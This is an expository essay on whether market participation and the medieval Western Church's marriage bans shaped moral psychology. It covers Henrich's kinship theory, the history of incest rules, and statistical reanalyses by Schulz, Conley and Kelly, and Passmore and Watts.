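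In a more recent experiment, reported in *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) randomly assigned paid data-entry workers in several countries to different market conditions. Once the workers finished, they got a chance to donate and answered a trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to harm one person to prevent a greater harm to others. In low-income countries, workers paid by tournament became more committed to moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, especially when outsiders were involved. This result counts against the idea that competition simply makes people callous. But a stricter answer to a trolley problem is not obviously better, and it may be a poor guide to how a person deals with customers.

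### Rolling dice in Greenland

A few weeks of trading can't reproduce a life spent in a market economy. In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) tested 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland where some residents already took part in the market economy and others depended on traditional subsistence.

Each person rolled a die in private and reported the number, with an incentive to report a high one. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but inflated reports would raise the group's average. An honest group should average about 3.5, and if one person in ten always claimed a six, the average would rise to 3.75. In some versions, a false report took money from either a fellow villager or an outsider.

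Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco found that people who took part in the market behaved more honestly toward anonymous others. Punditokraterne's *Apropos Grønland…* (2022) reports that people in the traditional economy tended to cheat, but held back when the victim would be a fellow villager rather than an outsider. A summary from Lund University adds that people in the market economy distinguished less between their own community and outsiders. So the two groups seem to differ largely in moral universalism, since villagers outside the market did show concern for fellow villagers.

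This comparison has an advantage over the evidence from Ethiopian herders because neighbors in one Greenlandic village share the same roads and officials. Participants also had no reason to fear getting caught lying about the die roll, so a shopkeeper who was honest only out of self-interest would have lied.

But nobody assigned these villagers to their work, and honest people may be more likely to get and keep a job in the market economy. Only an experiment that gave some villagers access to a market could rule this out.

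### How both findings can be true

The laboratory results conflict less with the results from Greenland than the mouse experiment first suggested. Trading made no clear difference in Zurich, and the average effect of competition in the 45 designs was tiny. Even a large effect in the laboratory would be compatible with the Greenland results, because Falk and Szech changed the situation for similar people, while Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco compared people with different lives in the same situation.

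Trading can make people more willing to harm others even if people who grew up with markets are less willing to do so, and neither effect can be inferred from the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people who grew up without markets would harm a stranger for money when deciding alone and 70% would do so while trading, compared with 40% and 50% of people who grew up with markets. An experiment in either group would find that trading raises the share by ten percentage points, while a comparison of the two groups would find that the share is twenty points lower among people from the market society.

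An hour of trading can change what people pay attention to and how responsible they feel, but it is much too short to teach them how those around them treat strangers, which children learn over many years. The games in small-scale societies and the dice task in Greenland could detect the effects of that learning, but an experiment with students mostly can't, because nearly all of them grew up in market societies.

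The experiments also differ in who gets hurt. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can refuse a bad offer, and in ordinary trade a cheated customer can complain or go elsewhere. The mouse and the leprosy patient had no part in the bargain and no way to punish anyone. McRorie points out that concern for reputation protects such outsiders poorly, because they depend on customers to object for them. Firms tend to lose more from cheating consumers than from breaking environmental rules. A market society could therefore teach people to be scrupulous with customers but careless about everyone else, including the workers who make the goods they sell.

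This can't be the whole explanation, though. The Italians who mailed lost letters had no dealings with the people named on the envelopes, and the Greenlanders were more honest even though they had no customers in the dice game. People seem to apply what they learn from living with markets beyond their trading partners, at least when they aren't in the middle of a deal. It would help to run the leprosy experiment among Greenlanders from each economy, both alone and in a market.

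A trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo comes closer to randomly assigning people to long exposure to markets. Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues (2022), in *Markets and the Making of ‘Modern’ Sensibilities?*, planned to study a program that gives people in randomly chosen villages a weekly motorbike taxi to the largest market in the city of Kananga, where they can buy and sell. People in villages with and without the taxi should be similar at the start, so later differences in their values would be much easier to attribute to the market than in Greenland. However, the taxi also brings people into contact with the city, which could itself affect their values. The trial's registry entry lists the program as unfinished and gives no results.

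## The medieval Church's marriage rules and the theory built on them

Researchers can study the effects of markets by experiment, for example by putting people in one for an hour or giving a village a taxi to one, but they can't assign people to clans. The argument that families shape moral psychology therefore relies on history, and much of it concerns the Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became Roman Catholicism. Between about 300 and 1200, its bishops and popes banned marriage between a growing range of relatives. Henrich argues that these rules broke up Europe's clans and, several steps later, made Europeans more individualist and more trusting of strangers.

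### Clans, cousins and separate households

A lineage is a group of people who trace their descent from one ancestor, usually through men only. A clan is a larger such group, whose members may not be able to trace every link. In many societies these groups own land together, judge disputes among their members and pay for harm that any member does to an outsider. Bilateral descent, which is normal in the West, counts the mother's and father's relatives equally. A woman's maternal cousins are then usually unrelated to her paternal cousins, so her relatives can't easily act as one group.

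Marriages can hold kin groups together. Cousin marriage renews ties between families that are already related. Polygyny, in which a man has more than one wife, gives him more in-laws and a better chance of an heir. Under the levirate, a widow marries her dead husband's brother, and under the sororate, a widower marries his dead wife's sister. Both customs keep the two families allied after a spouse dies. Where a new couple sets up a separate household (neolocal residence), the older generation has less control over the younger.

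Henrich uses "intensive kinship" to mean family organization with dense, binding ties, for example through clans, cousin marriage and shared extended households. *WEIRD Families*, a chapter of his 2020 book, looks for five traits of Western families in a database of more than 1,200 preindustrial societies. About 28% had bilateral descent, 25% had little or no marriage between relatives, 15% allowed only one spouse at a time, 8% lived mainly in nuclear families, and 5% expected new couples to live on their own. Half the societies had none of these traits, and only 0.7% had all five.

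### From Elvira to sixth cousins

The earliest rules mostly concerned in-laws. At the Synod of Elvira in Spain, about 305, bishops barred a man from Communion for five years if he married his dead wife's sister. In 315, a synod at Neocaesarea, in what is now Turkey, banned levirate marriage, in which a widow marries her dead husband's brother, although the Book of Deuteronomy approves of it. The emperor Theodosius banned marriage between first cousins in the 380s, but within about 25 years his successors had legalized it in the East and allowed exemptions in the West.

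*Inzestverbot und Gesetzgebung* (Ubl 2008), a history of the incest laws between 300 and 1100, describes the laws as growing in two surges rather than steadily. The first came around 500. Bishop Avitus of Vienne was dismayed that people ignored the ban on marrying a dead wife's sister, and in 517 his council at Epaone forbade marriage to in-laws and to first and second cousins, though couples already married could stay together. Southon (2017) traces the new concern with in-laws to a few marriages that anonymous informers had reported. Over the next century, most church councils in the Frankish kingdoms addressed incest.

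About 600, Pope Gregory I set looser rules for the newly converted English, telling his missionaries to forbid marriage to first cousins, stepmothers and brothers' widows. The Carolingian kings of the Franks later backed stricter rules with state power. A synod in 756 forbade marriage between third cousins and ordered married second cousins to separate. In 802 Charlemagne told priests and elders to investigate a couple's ancestry before the wedding.

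The second surge, around 1000, depended on a change in how the Church counted degrees of kinship. Roman law counted each birth from one relative up to the common ancestor and down to the other, so first cousins were related in the fourth degree. The Church came to count only the generations back to the ancestor, which put first cousins in the second degree. Bans "to the seventh degree" were already old. New Advent cites one in a papal letter of 732, along with a canon lawyer's view that it must have meant Roman degrees. Such a ban reached just beyond second cousins under the Roman count, but the Church's count extended it to sixth cousins, who share an ancestor born two or three centuries earlier.

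Ubl argues that nobody made it a general rule to ban marriages within the seventh degree, by the Church's count, until 1003. The German king Henry II, who had taken power the year before, attacked a rival nobleman's marriage as incestuous to assert his authority. Bishop Burchard of Worms then forged older texts to make the wider ban look traditional. In 1059 Pope Nicholas II ordered bishops to excommunicate any man who refused to send away a wife within the seventh degree, according to the University of Oregon's *Late Medieval Canon Law on Marriage*.

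In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council cut the ban on marrying relatives back to the fourth degree, or third cousins. By then the ban had become a popular way to get out of a marriage. Philip II of France married Ingeborg of Denmark in 1193, shuddered at the sight of her the next day, and within eighty days had a family tree showing that she was related to his first wife. *The paradox of marriage law* (Duggan 2014) explains that the council reasoned that God's laws can't change but human laws, including many of the Church's, can. Yet *Two models of incest* (Rolker 2012) quotes a French poem from the same century that credits the ban on the fourth degree to Jesus himself. One poem is slight evidence, but it suggests that people could easily mistake a recent compromise for divine law.

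### How many spouses a ban removes

Suppose every couple has one son and one daughter, and relatives never marry. Ada's family then looks like this:

```
   Grandparents             Grandparents
   /          \             /           \
 Aunt        Father ==== Mother        Uncle
 /  \                |                 /  \
son  daughter       Ada              son  daughter
```

She has four first cousins, two of them men. One generation further back there are twice as many couples, and each has twice as many descendants of Ada's age outside her own line, so she has 16 second cousins. In general she has 4ⁿ cousins of the *n*th kind. A ban as far as sixth cousins therefore removes

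(4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096)/2 = 2,730

possible husbands.

| Most distant cousins banned | Example | Male cousins ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gregory I's rule for the English, about 600 | 2 |
| Second | Epaone, 517 | 10 |
| Third | Fourth Lateran Council, 1215 | 42 |
| Sixth | Rome, 1059 | 2,730 |

Henrich gives the same total for sixth cousins, and estimates that adding cousins' parents, children and surviving spouses could bring the number of forbidden relatives of both sexes to 10,000. The real numbers were lower, because medieval people's ancestors were often related to each other. But nobody could name all 128 ancestors in the seventh generation, so Ubl concludes that no couple could prove that their marriage was lawful. The Carolingian ban was far more practical, because it hardly went beyond the relatives people knew.

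### Heirs, second wives and consent

The Church also blocked most of the ways to replace a missing heir. By Henrich's figures, about a fifth of families in any generation have no children and another fifth have children of only one sex, so a lineage that passes through sons will eventually run out of them. Roman families could adopt an heir, but the law codes of the new Christian kingdoms had no procedure for giving an adopted child full kinship and inheritance rights, and English law had none until 1926. An English synod in 673 also barred remarriage after divorce, even a legitimate one, so a man could not seek an heir by leaving his wife and marrying again.

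Concubines, whom Henrich calls secondary wives, had often supplied an heir when the first wife had no sons. Churchmen countered this by promoting the idea of illegitimacy, under which children born outside a Christian marriage could not inherit. The powerful were slow to comply. Charlemagne, who made suppressing incest a political priority, had 18 children by ten known wives and concubines.

Church law also required the bride and groom to consent in public, which made it harder for fathers to use their daughters' marriages to build alliances. Churchmen encouraged couples to set up their own households, and encouraged people to own land individually and leave it by will. Henrich calls all these rules the Marriage and Family Program, although he grants that they were not a coherent program, at least at first.

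### Jack Goody and the Church's interest in bequests

In 1983 the anthropologist Jack Goody proposed that the Church made these rules because it wanted land. People without heirs were more likely to leave their property to the Church, so it benefited from rules that made heirs scarce. Goody thought the ban on cousin marriage helped by scattering family estates and weakening families' attachment to them. *WEIRD Families* reports that by 900 the Church owned about a third of the cultivated land in western Europe.

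Ubl credits Goody with seeing that the rules needed an explanation, but reports that other scholars have uniformly rejected the one he gave. Some of them deny that cousin marriage was usual in the western Roman Empire. It is also unclear why a family with scattered fields would be more willing to give them away than a family with a compact estate. No church writer described such a plan, and nothing guaranteed that it would work.

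The medievalist David d'Avray objected that Goody's theory assumes a permanent cold war between the Church and the nobility. Ubl adds that until the eleventh century, bishops were mostly noblemen who shared many of their relatives' interests, and kings and emperors did as much as bishops to extend the bans. *An unresolved riddle* (De Jong 1998) and de Jong's earlier work also persuaded Ubl that laypeople came to value a Christian marriage free of incest.

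The historian Michael Mitterauer noted that the Byzantine and Armenian churches also widened their marriage bans, but only the Western Church became one of the largest landowners. The timing also fits Goody's theory poorly. The Church later earned money from dispensations, or official exemptions from the rules, but it had no such system when Burchard promoted the ban on marrying sixth cousins, and he opposed exceptions on principle.

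Ubl doubts that any single cause explains eight centuries of lawmaking. He attributes a large part of it to chance and another to a change in what laws were for. Roman emperors had mostly legislated for practical purposes. After the western empire fell, bishops and kings also used laws to proclaim what a Christian society should be, and they warned that God would punish incest with plague or invasion.

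Henrich disagrees with Goody on a narrower point. He thinks the rules made the Church richer, but he doesn't think anyone had to design them to do so. Religions tried many different marriage rules, and the Zoroastrians of Persia even favored marriage between siblings. Rules that brought in converts and money tended to spread, whether the people who made them were greedy or devout. This answers the objection that nobody wrote down a plan, but not the one about scattered fields, because this explanation still requires the ban on cousin marriage to have enriched the Church. Henrich can reply that the ban also weakened the clans that competed with the Church for people's loyalty.

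### Henrich's causal chain

The causal chain starts with the rules' effect on families. A widow could no longer marry her late husband's brother, so she often left with her dowry, and the alliance between the two families ended. Lineages without heirs died out, and land that relatives would once have inherited went to the Church through deathbed bequests. In the Frankish heartland and England, peasant couples who needed farm help hired teenagers from unrelated households. By about 1000, surveys of landed estates recorded small monogamous families with two to four children.

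People without a clan still needed protection and help in sickness. Henrich argues that they turned to groups they could choose to join, such as religious orders, guilds, self-governing towns and universities. Early English monasteries were often family businesses, in which one brother succeeded another as abbot. From the tenth century, new orders had written charters and elected their abbots. People who owed less to their relatives could also move to towns and trade with strangers, and such trade works better under rules that apply to everyone.

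In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), Schulz, Henrich and colleagues explain how the Church's marriage rules could have changed people's psychology. Children in a dense network of kin do well if they conform, obey their elders and put insiders first, while children who will have to find their own friends, employers and spouses have more reason to develop talents of their own and deal fairly with strangers. As they grow up, both groups adopt their habits as values.

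The same reasoning applies to the weight people give to intentions. Early European law codes usually set the same payment for an accidental killing as for a deliberate one, because the killer's kin group owed it to the victim's for the loss of a member. When individuals, rather than their kin groups, answer for their acts, it makes more sense to ask what they meant to do.

Henrich thinks some of this was deliberate. Churchmen wanted to stop what they considered incest, and they promoted wills partly because they hoped to benefit from them. Frankish kings supported the marriage rules partly because the rules kept noble families from forming lasting alliances. But he believes nobody foresaw, or could have foreseen, the new associations, the growth of markets or the change in psychology. Henrich (2022) calls the whole development "a fluke" in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*.

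Once markets and towns had grown, they weakened kinship further, so the influence ran in both directions. Henrich still argues that the Church's influence came first. When two critics suggested that trade, cities or wealth might explain the change, he replied that Europe was a relative backwater when its families began to change, and that richer and more urban societies elsewhere had kept their clans.

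That is a reasonable argument about the order of events, but the theory is right only if every step holds. If there are four steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has only a 41% chance. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no historical natural experiment that would settle the causal question.

### How far people obeyed

The rules could change families only if people followed them, and Henrich concedes that there are no statistics on cousin marriage between 500 and 1200. He points instead to signs of resistance. The Lombards of Italy asked the pope to let them marry their more distant cousins, and Icelanders paid for permission to marry relatives. This resistance is good evidence that the rules went beyond existing customs, but weaker evidence that most people complied, since councils may have kept repeating the bans because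 people ignored them.

Henrich also finds traces of the change in language. European languages once had separate words for relatives such as a mother's brother, but most western European languages later lost them. English speakers began to call a brother's wife a "sister-in-law," meaning a sister under church law. German terms for in-laws changed in a similar way, but Yiddish, which Jews spoke outside the Church's authority, kept the old ones.

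The Yiddish comparison suggests that the Church influenced how people thought about in-laws, but the dates of the wider change in kinship terms give Henrich's theory less support. He dates the change to about 700 in the Romance languages and says such changes usually lag behind family life by a few centuries. If so, families in Italy, Spain and France were already changing by about 400 or 500, before most of the Church's marriage bans. The dates fit his theory better in English and German, where the change was well underway by 1100.

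Ubl found some evidence of obedience among the Frankish elite. Several Carolingian rulers married women about as distantly related as third cousins, which was right at the limit, and he could not confirm any marriage between second cousins. In Catalonia, on the edge of the kingdom, the ruling counts seem to have married first and second cousins. They also put members of their own families in charge of the bishoprics, so no independent bishop was likely to object. These family trees are partly guesswork, and they cover only the elite. Henrich suspects that the rules had most effect on people in the middle, who were prosperous enough for the Church to notice but not powerful enough to get around it.

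Some people invoked the rules when they wanted to end a marriage. A council at Chalon in 813 heard of women who sponsored their own children at confirmation, which made them spiritual kin to their husbands and so, they hoped, free to leave. The bishops made such women do penance and stay married. Ubl takes cases like this as proof that laypeople knew the rules well. In the twelfth century, kings and nobles used blood relationship as an excuse to end their marriages, with more success.

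The popes made exceptions too. Duggan lists temporary relaxations for Greenland, Sweden and part of Croatia, and permission for individual bishops to leave some existing couples alone. She reports that Alexander III refused to relax the rules more generally because the only precedent he could find was Gregory's concession to the English. When a pope excommunicated the future William the Conqueror and his wife for marrying as distant cousins, each built an abbey to get the penalty lifted.

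The ban on sixth cousins probably did little to dissolve Europe's clans. It lasted only about two centuries, nobody could fully obey it, and by Henrich's own account the Church had largely reshaped English kinship by about 1000. The older bans on second and third cousins are more likely to have done so, because people could follow them and bishops had centuries to enforce them.

Those older bans raise a problem for the comparison with the Eastern Church, the ancestor of Orthodox Christianity. Schulz and colleagues say that the Eastern Church adopted fewer of the rules, adopted them later and enforced them less enthusiastically, so they expect it to have affected psychology less. Ubl thinks the two churches' marriage rules developed roughly in parallel until about 1000. Eastern law banned marriage between second cousins in 741, later than bishops in Gaul, who had done so by 506, but it was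 in some ways stricter about in-laws. Ubl also reports that hardly any sources show how the Byzantines applied their marriage law between the seventh and tenth centuries, so there is little basis for saying that they enforced it less. If enforcement was similar, some of the difference between eastern and western families must have another cause, perhaps the Frankish kings or the way western estates organized labor.

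Henrich's theory allows for variation within the West. Ireland became Christian early but did not adopt the Roman incest rules until 1101, and its clans kept running mills and monasteries for centuries. Lineages and blood feuds also survived in the marshes of Friesland long after they had disappeared nearby.

### The objection about slavery and colonialism

Henrich's book also claims that Western psychology helped make the West rich. In a 2022 symposium on the book, the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes called it a major contribution but objected that it leaves out much of how the West got rich. He found the word "colonialism" twice and "slavery" three times in its 583 pages. He criticized a graph of average American income since 1800 because the average does not show that slaveholders took what enslaved people produced. Fuentes thinks slavery and conquest were partly responsible for Western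 prosperity, and he asks whether the psychology Henrich describes might have helped bring them about.

In his reply, Henrich calls colonialism, slavery and scientific racism "phenomena to be explained" rather than first causes. The Romans, the Aztecs and many others also conquered and enslaved people, so he argues that conquest alone can't explain why Europe came to dominate. He also rejects the suggestion that his account resembles racist ones. He says it explains differences between regions of the same European country, which no theory about white people could do, and traces them to an accident of church law. He also says Fuentes is following postmodernist orthodoxy, but this doesn't strengthen Henrich's argument.

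If Henrich's dates are correct, he is right about the origins of the psychology. Europe's families had changed by 1500, before the Atlantic empires, so those empires can't have started the process. He is less convincing about prosperity, because slavery could have made Europeans and Americans much richer even if it had earlier causes.

For moral psychology, the more important question is which strangers Europeans thought deserved fair treatment. Merchants could deal fairly with trading partners they had never met and still buy and sell human beings. In an endnote that Fuentes quotes, Henrich says that slavery bothered the American founders because it contradicted their belief in universal rights. He writes that they knew they would eventually have to end slavery or decide that the enslaved were a different kind of creation. The second option would have let them keep their belief in universal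 rights while excluding enslaved people from those rights.

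## Statistical tests linking Church exposure and kinship to psychology today

If Henrich is right about the medieval Church, people whose ancestors lived under it for longer should think somewhat differently today. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Beauchamp and Henrich tested this in a 2019 paper. They predicted that populations with more centuries under the Western Church would have less intensive kinship, and that populations with either feature would be more individualistic, less conformist, and fairer and more trusting toward strangers. They compared countries, then regions within European countries, then the children of immigrants.

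### Counting centuries under a Church

Church exposure is the number of years a population lived under the Western or the Eastern Church before 1500. Schulz and colleagues stop counting at 1500 because the Western Church's campaign against incest was most intense in the Middle Ages, and because they can adjust for later migration. Suppose 60% of a country's people descend from places with 900 years of exposure and the rest from places with none. The country's exposure is 0.6 × 900 = 540 years, even if neither Church was present there before 1500.

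Within Europe, they measured Church exposure by the spread of bishoprics. They divided the map into cells of roughly 14 by 7 kilometers and checked, for every half-century from 550 to 1500, whether each cell had an active bishopric within 100 kilometers, or two to three days' travel. A region's exposure is the average over all its cells and half-centuries. If half of a region had a bishopric nearby throughout and the other half only from the midpoint, its exposure is three-quarters of the period, or a little over 700 years.

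A nearby bishop could preach against cousin marriage, but the measure of Church exposure doesn't capture whether anyone obeyed. It would count even the Catalan bishoprics held by relatives of the ruling families.

### Scoring a society's families

The Kinship Intensity Index is based on the Ethnographic Atlas, which records the customs of 1,291 populations before industrialization, on average around 1900. It combines five traits: a preference for marrying cousins, marriage to several wives, extended families living together, descent through one side of the family, and communities in which clans live close together or people marry only within the community. Schulz and colleagues standardize each trait to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then average the five scores.

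This example scores an invented society, treating each trait as present or absent. The shares of societies with each of the first four traits follow from Henrich's counts of preindustrial societies, and the fifth share is made up. If a share *p* of societies have a trait, its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For marriage to more than one spouse, *p* is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.357, so a society that allows it scores (1 − 0.85)/0.357 = 0.42.

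| Trait | Share of societies with it | Score if present | Score if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage between relatives | 75% | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| More than one spouse | 85% | 0.42 | −2.38 |
| Households larger than a nuclear family | 92% | 0.29 | −3.39 |
| Descent mainly through one side | 72% | 0.62 | −1.60 |
| Close-knit clans or communities | 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

A society with every trait except marriage between relatives would score

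(−1.73 + 0.42 + 0.29 + 0.62 + 1.00)/5 = 0.12,

which is slightly above average. If its people also married their cousins, it would score 0.58. A society with none of the traits would score −2.02. Most societies had most of these customs, so a society stands out far more by lacking them than by having them all, and northwestern Europe lacked them.

The Atlas covers only some of the world's peoples, so Schulz and colleagues used language family trees to extend the scores to 7,651 groups. They then averaged the scores within each country, weighting each group by its population. Because some groups get their scores from linguistic relatives, related peoples may look more alike than they are.

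As a second measure, they collected twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage. For regions of Italy, Spain and France, they used the number of couples who asked the pope for permission to marry a first cousin. These rates have the advantage of recording what people did, and they date from only a few decades before researchers measured people's psychology.

### Twenty-four measures of psychology

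Schulz and colleagues assembled 24 outcomes from existing research: five on individualism and independence, six on conformity and obedience, and thirteen on impersonal prosociality, meaning fairness, trust and cooperation toward strangers. They say they chose the outcomes before running the analysis, which makes it less likely that they kept only those that supported their hypothesis.

Some of the psychological measures are survey answers, such as whether people think it is important to teach children obedience. Others come from tasks. In one, people decide whether a rabbit belongs with a dog, which is also an animal, or with a carrot, which rabbits eat. In another, students hear their peers misjudge the length of a line and then give their own answer aloud. Students also play a dice game like the one in Greenland, except that a six pays nothing. Honest students would report a three, four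 or five half the time.

A few outcomes come from ordinary life. United Nations diplomats in New York once had immunity from parking fines, and researchers counted the unpaid tickets per diplomat from each country. They also compared rates of unpaid, anonymous blood donation. In the most direct test of loyalty against impartial rules, people say whether they would lie in court to help a friend whose reckless driving had killed a pedestrian.

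The main survey measure of trust subtracts trust in family, neighbors and acquaintances from trust in foreigners, new acquaintances and people of other religions. This fits the theory, which concerns the gap between insiders and outsiders. But if people in two countries trusted outsiders equally, the country where people trusted their families less would count as more impersonally prosocial.

Seventeen of the outcomes are available for countries. Schulz and colleagues averaged them into one scale, reversing some so that a higher score always means a more individualistic and impersonal psychology.

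### What the comparison of countries shows

Across countries, Western Church exposure correlates with the combined scale at 0.63. Among the individual measures, exposure correlates with relative trust in outsiders at 0.57, with unpaid parking tickets at −0.47, and with both high claims in the dice game and willingness to lie for the friend at −0.69. Its correlation with how much people value behaving properly is almost zero (0.01).

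Kinship gives similar results. When Schulz and colleagues correlated the 17 outcomes with the Kinship Intensity Index and with cousin marriage, 33 of the 34 correlations had the expected sign, and 29 were statistically significant. Some correlations rest on very few countries. For example, the correlation of −0.98 between cousin marriage and contributions in a public goods game with punishment uses data from at most fifteen. Bowles cited the same game as evidence for the benefits of the rule of law, so data from the same students in Boston and Muscat support two different explanations.

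Geography could produce such patterns, so Schulz and colleagues adjusted for distance from the equator, farmland quality, distance to water, and rugged terrain. After these adjustments, an additional 500 years under the Western Church was associated with a change of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in four outcomes, including relative trust in outsiders. It was also associated with a Kinship Intensity Index 1.2 standard deviations lower and a 91% lower rate of cousin marriage (for example, about 1% of marriages instead of 10%).

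One result disappeared after the adjustment. Countries with longer Church exposure put less value on obedience in children in the unadjusted analysis, but the adjusted relationship was close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction.

Most results held when Schulz and colleagues adjusted for disease, crops, religion and continent. This claim excludes irrigation potential, whose effect they discuss separately. Irrigation is a plausible rival explanation because families who share canals have to work together and defend the same land, which could favor clans regardless of what the Church did. The main results within Europe and within Italy held when they controlled for irrigation potential.

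The Eastern Church is a useful comparison because, according to Schulz and colleagues, it never adopted the Western Church's broad ban on cousin marriage. After the geographic adjustments, a century under the Western Church raised the combined scale by 0.13, while the same time under the Eastern Church made no difference. But the Eastern estimate is imprecise because few countries were under that Church.

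Comparing countries can't rule out wealth, government or law as causes of psychological differences. Adjusting for these factors is also risky, because trust may itself make a population richer and better governed. Schulz and colleagues describe such analyses as potentially full of confounding factors, so they turned to comparing regions.

### Regions of the same country

Naples and Milan, like other regions of one country, share a parliament, courts and currency. If Church exposure still predicts psychological differences between such regions, today's national institutions can't be the explanation. Schulz and colleagues matched Church exposure in 440 regions of 36 European countries to surveys of more than 200,000 people. An additional thousand years of exposure was associated with roughly a tenth of a standard deviation more individualism, trust and belief in other people's fairness. Conformity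 was lower by slightly more than that.

Schulz and colleagues call these effects large, considering that all of Europe was Christian by 1500. But they are small for predicting what any one person is like. If trust follows a bell curve, a random person from the more exposed region would be more trusting than a random person from the less exposed one about 53% of the time. The measure covers only 950 years, so a difference of a thousand years is slightly more than the maximum possible.

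To test other explanations, Schulz and colleagues adjusted for Roman roads, medieval universities and monasteries, population density in the year 500, and later Soviet rule, as well as people's income and education. In 40 such models, all the estimates had the expected sign and 34 were significant. The pattern also held within the formerly socialist countries alone. The researchers still say they can't fully rule out the possibility that the Church brought other influences with it or expanded first into places that were already different.

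Regional rates of cousin marriage were available only for Italy, Spain, France and Turkey. In the 2022 symposium on Henrich's book, the sociologist Fenggang Yang objected that the results depend heavily on Turkey, where cousin marriage is much more common. He judged that without Turkey, the line relating cousin marriage to trust would be flat. Schulz and colleagues partly answer this with models that compare regions only within each country, so Turkey's difference from the other countries can't affect the results. In these models, more cousin marriage still went with less trust, less belief in others' fairness and more conformity, though not every estimate was significant. The results for individualism were not significant.

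The most concrete evidence comes from 92 Italian provinces. The average was 28 bags of donated blood per 1,000 residents, and provinces with twice the rate of cousin marriage donated about 8 fewer. In the provinces with the most cousin marriage, under 30% of households used checks and about 40% of wealth was kept in cash. In those with almost none, over 60% of households used checks and under 15% of wealth was in cash. The blood donation result held after adjusting for the borders of the old kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so it does not simply reflect the gap between north and south.

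Baldassarri's lost-letter experiment found a similar pattern in Italy for market integration. Provinces with many exporting firms may well be the ones where cousin marriage is rare, so a model that includes both measures would be a better test of either theory.

### The children of immigrants

Schulz and colleagues compared about 14,000 people, all born in Europe to immigrant mothers, with others living in the same country. For example, two people who grew up in Germany, one with a mother from Turkey and one with a mother from Spain, both went to German schools and live under German law. If they differ in ways that match their mothers' countries of origin, the difference must have come through their families or communities, or from how other people treat them.

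The table gives the change in each outcome, as a percentage of a standard deviation, for an additional thousand years of exposure in the mother's country of origin.

| Outcome | Western Church | Eastern Church |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism and independence | +24% | +35% |
| Conformity and obedience | −29% | −53% |
| Trust in most people | +20% | +25% |
| Belief that most people are fair | +16% | +2% |

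The Western Church's effects are as predicted, at 16 to 29% of a standard deviation. The Eastern Church's effects should be weaker if it did less to break up families, but three of the four are larger than the Western ones. The differences could be due to chance, and the Eastern estimate for trust is uncertain. Still, these results fit Ubl's doubts about how much the two churches' marriage rules differed. They could also mean that centuries of any organized Christianity had similar effects, whatever it taught about cousin marriage.

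The results for kinship are more consistent. People whose mothers came from countries with more intensive kinship were less individualistic, more conformist and less trusting, by 8 to 12% of a standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in the kinship index. The estimates were similar, though less certain, among people whose mothers came from countries with less than 120 years under the Western Church's marriage rules. So kinship seems to matter even where the medieval Church had little or no influence. Schulz and colleagues also compared people whose families came from the same country but different ethnic groups, using the language they spoke at home to identify the group. The estimates had the same signs, although those for trust and fairness were only marginally significant.

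The design can't separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes, since parents pass on both. Schulz and colleagues don't rule out that long-lasting institutions favored some genetic variants. But they think cultural transmission was central, because the differences follow fairly recent historical events and appear even between regions of the same country.

The survey questions answered by immigrants' children and by people in the 440 regions also cover less than the theory does. "Trust" here means agreeing that most people can be trusted, and "fairness" means expecting others to treat you fairly. Both are beliefs about other people, so someone could hold them and still cheat a stranger. The dice game, parking tickets and blood donations are better evidence of conduct, but those comparisons are between countries or Italian provinces, where living conditions differ.

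### Why related nations are not separate tests

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States all have long Church exposure and individualistic populations, but they are closer to one confirmation of the theory than to four. All four took their main language, much of their law and many of their family customs from Britain. If something other than the Church made the British individualistic, these countries would have inherited that too.

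Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If *n* countries all resemble each other with a correlation of *r*, they provide as much information about an average as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent countries. Ten countries with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. A researcher who counts them as ten will be much too confident. As Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) put it, nations are connected by proximity and shared cultural ancestry, and ignoring this inflates the rate of false positives. In a tutorial, Claessens recommends Bayesian models that take these connections into account.

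Geographic proximity causes the same problem as shared ancestry, because neighboring places resemble each other in almost everything. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, first circulated in 2019, the economist Morgan Kelly regressed one set of artificial spatial noise on another and found that even modest resemblance between neighbors greatly exaggerated statistical significance. In a later version, Conley and Kelly (2024) placed 250 imaginary towns on a map and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. The two values were unrelated, but each was similar among nearby towns. With an ordinary analysis, they found a statistically significant relationship between the two in 38% of trials, when the expected rate was about 5%.

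They then reexamined 30 published studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past, including one on kinship by Schulz with 85 observations. Its original result had a *p*-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong less than one time in a thousand. After simple controls for latitude and world region, the *p*-value was 0.039. With a more flexible control for location, it was between 0.19 and 0.28, depending on how they calculated the margin of error. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level.

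Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove any individual study, and that an effect may exist even if the data can't establish it. Their test removes any smooth pattern across the map and usually divides the observations into only four large blocks, so a relationship has to be very strong to count as significant. The Western Church spread from particular places, so the test removes some of the variation that would be evidence for Henrich's theory if the theory were true. But that variation would also exist if something else had spread from the same places.

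### Passmore and Watts's reanalysis

Passmore and Watts (2022), in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, applied this criticism to the link between the Church and kinship. They first repeated Schulz and colleagues' analysis of countries and got almost the same result. Each century under the Western Church was associated with a Kinship Intensity Index 0.23 standard deviations lower (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27).

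They then placed 148 nations on a family tree of the world's languages, using each nation's most widely spoken language. A program had built the tree by comparing the words for 40 concepts. Nations on nearby branches presumably share more history, so the model no longer treated their similar families as independent evidence. The effect of a century of exposure fell to 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.10), which reduces the effect of 500 years from 1.15 standard deviations to 0.3. The remaining differences in kinship followed the language tree very closely, scoring 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

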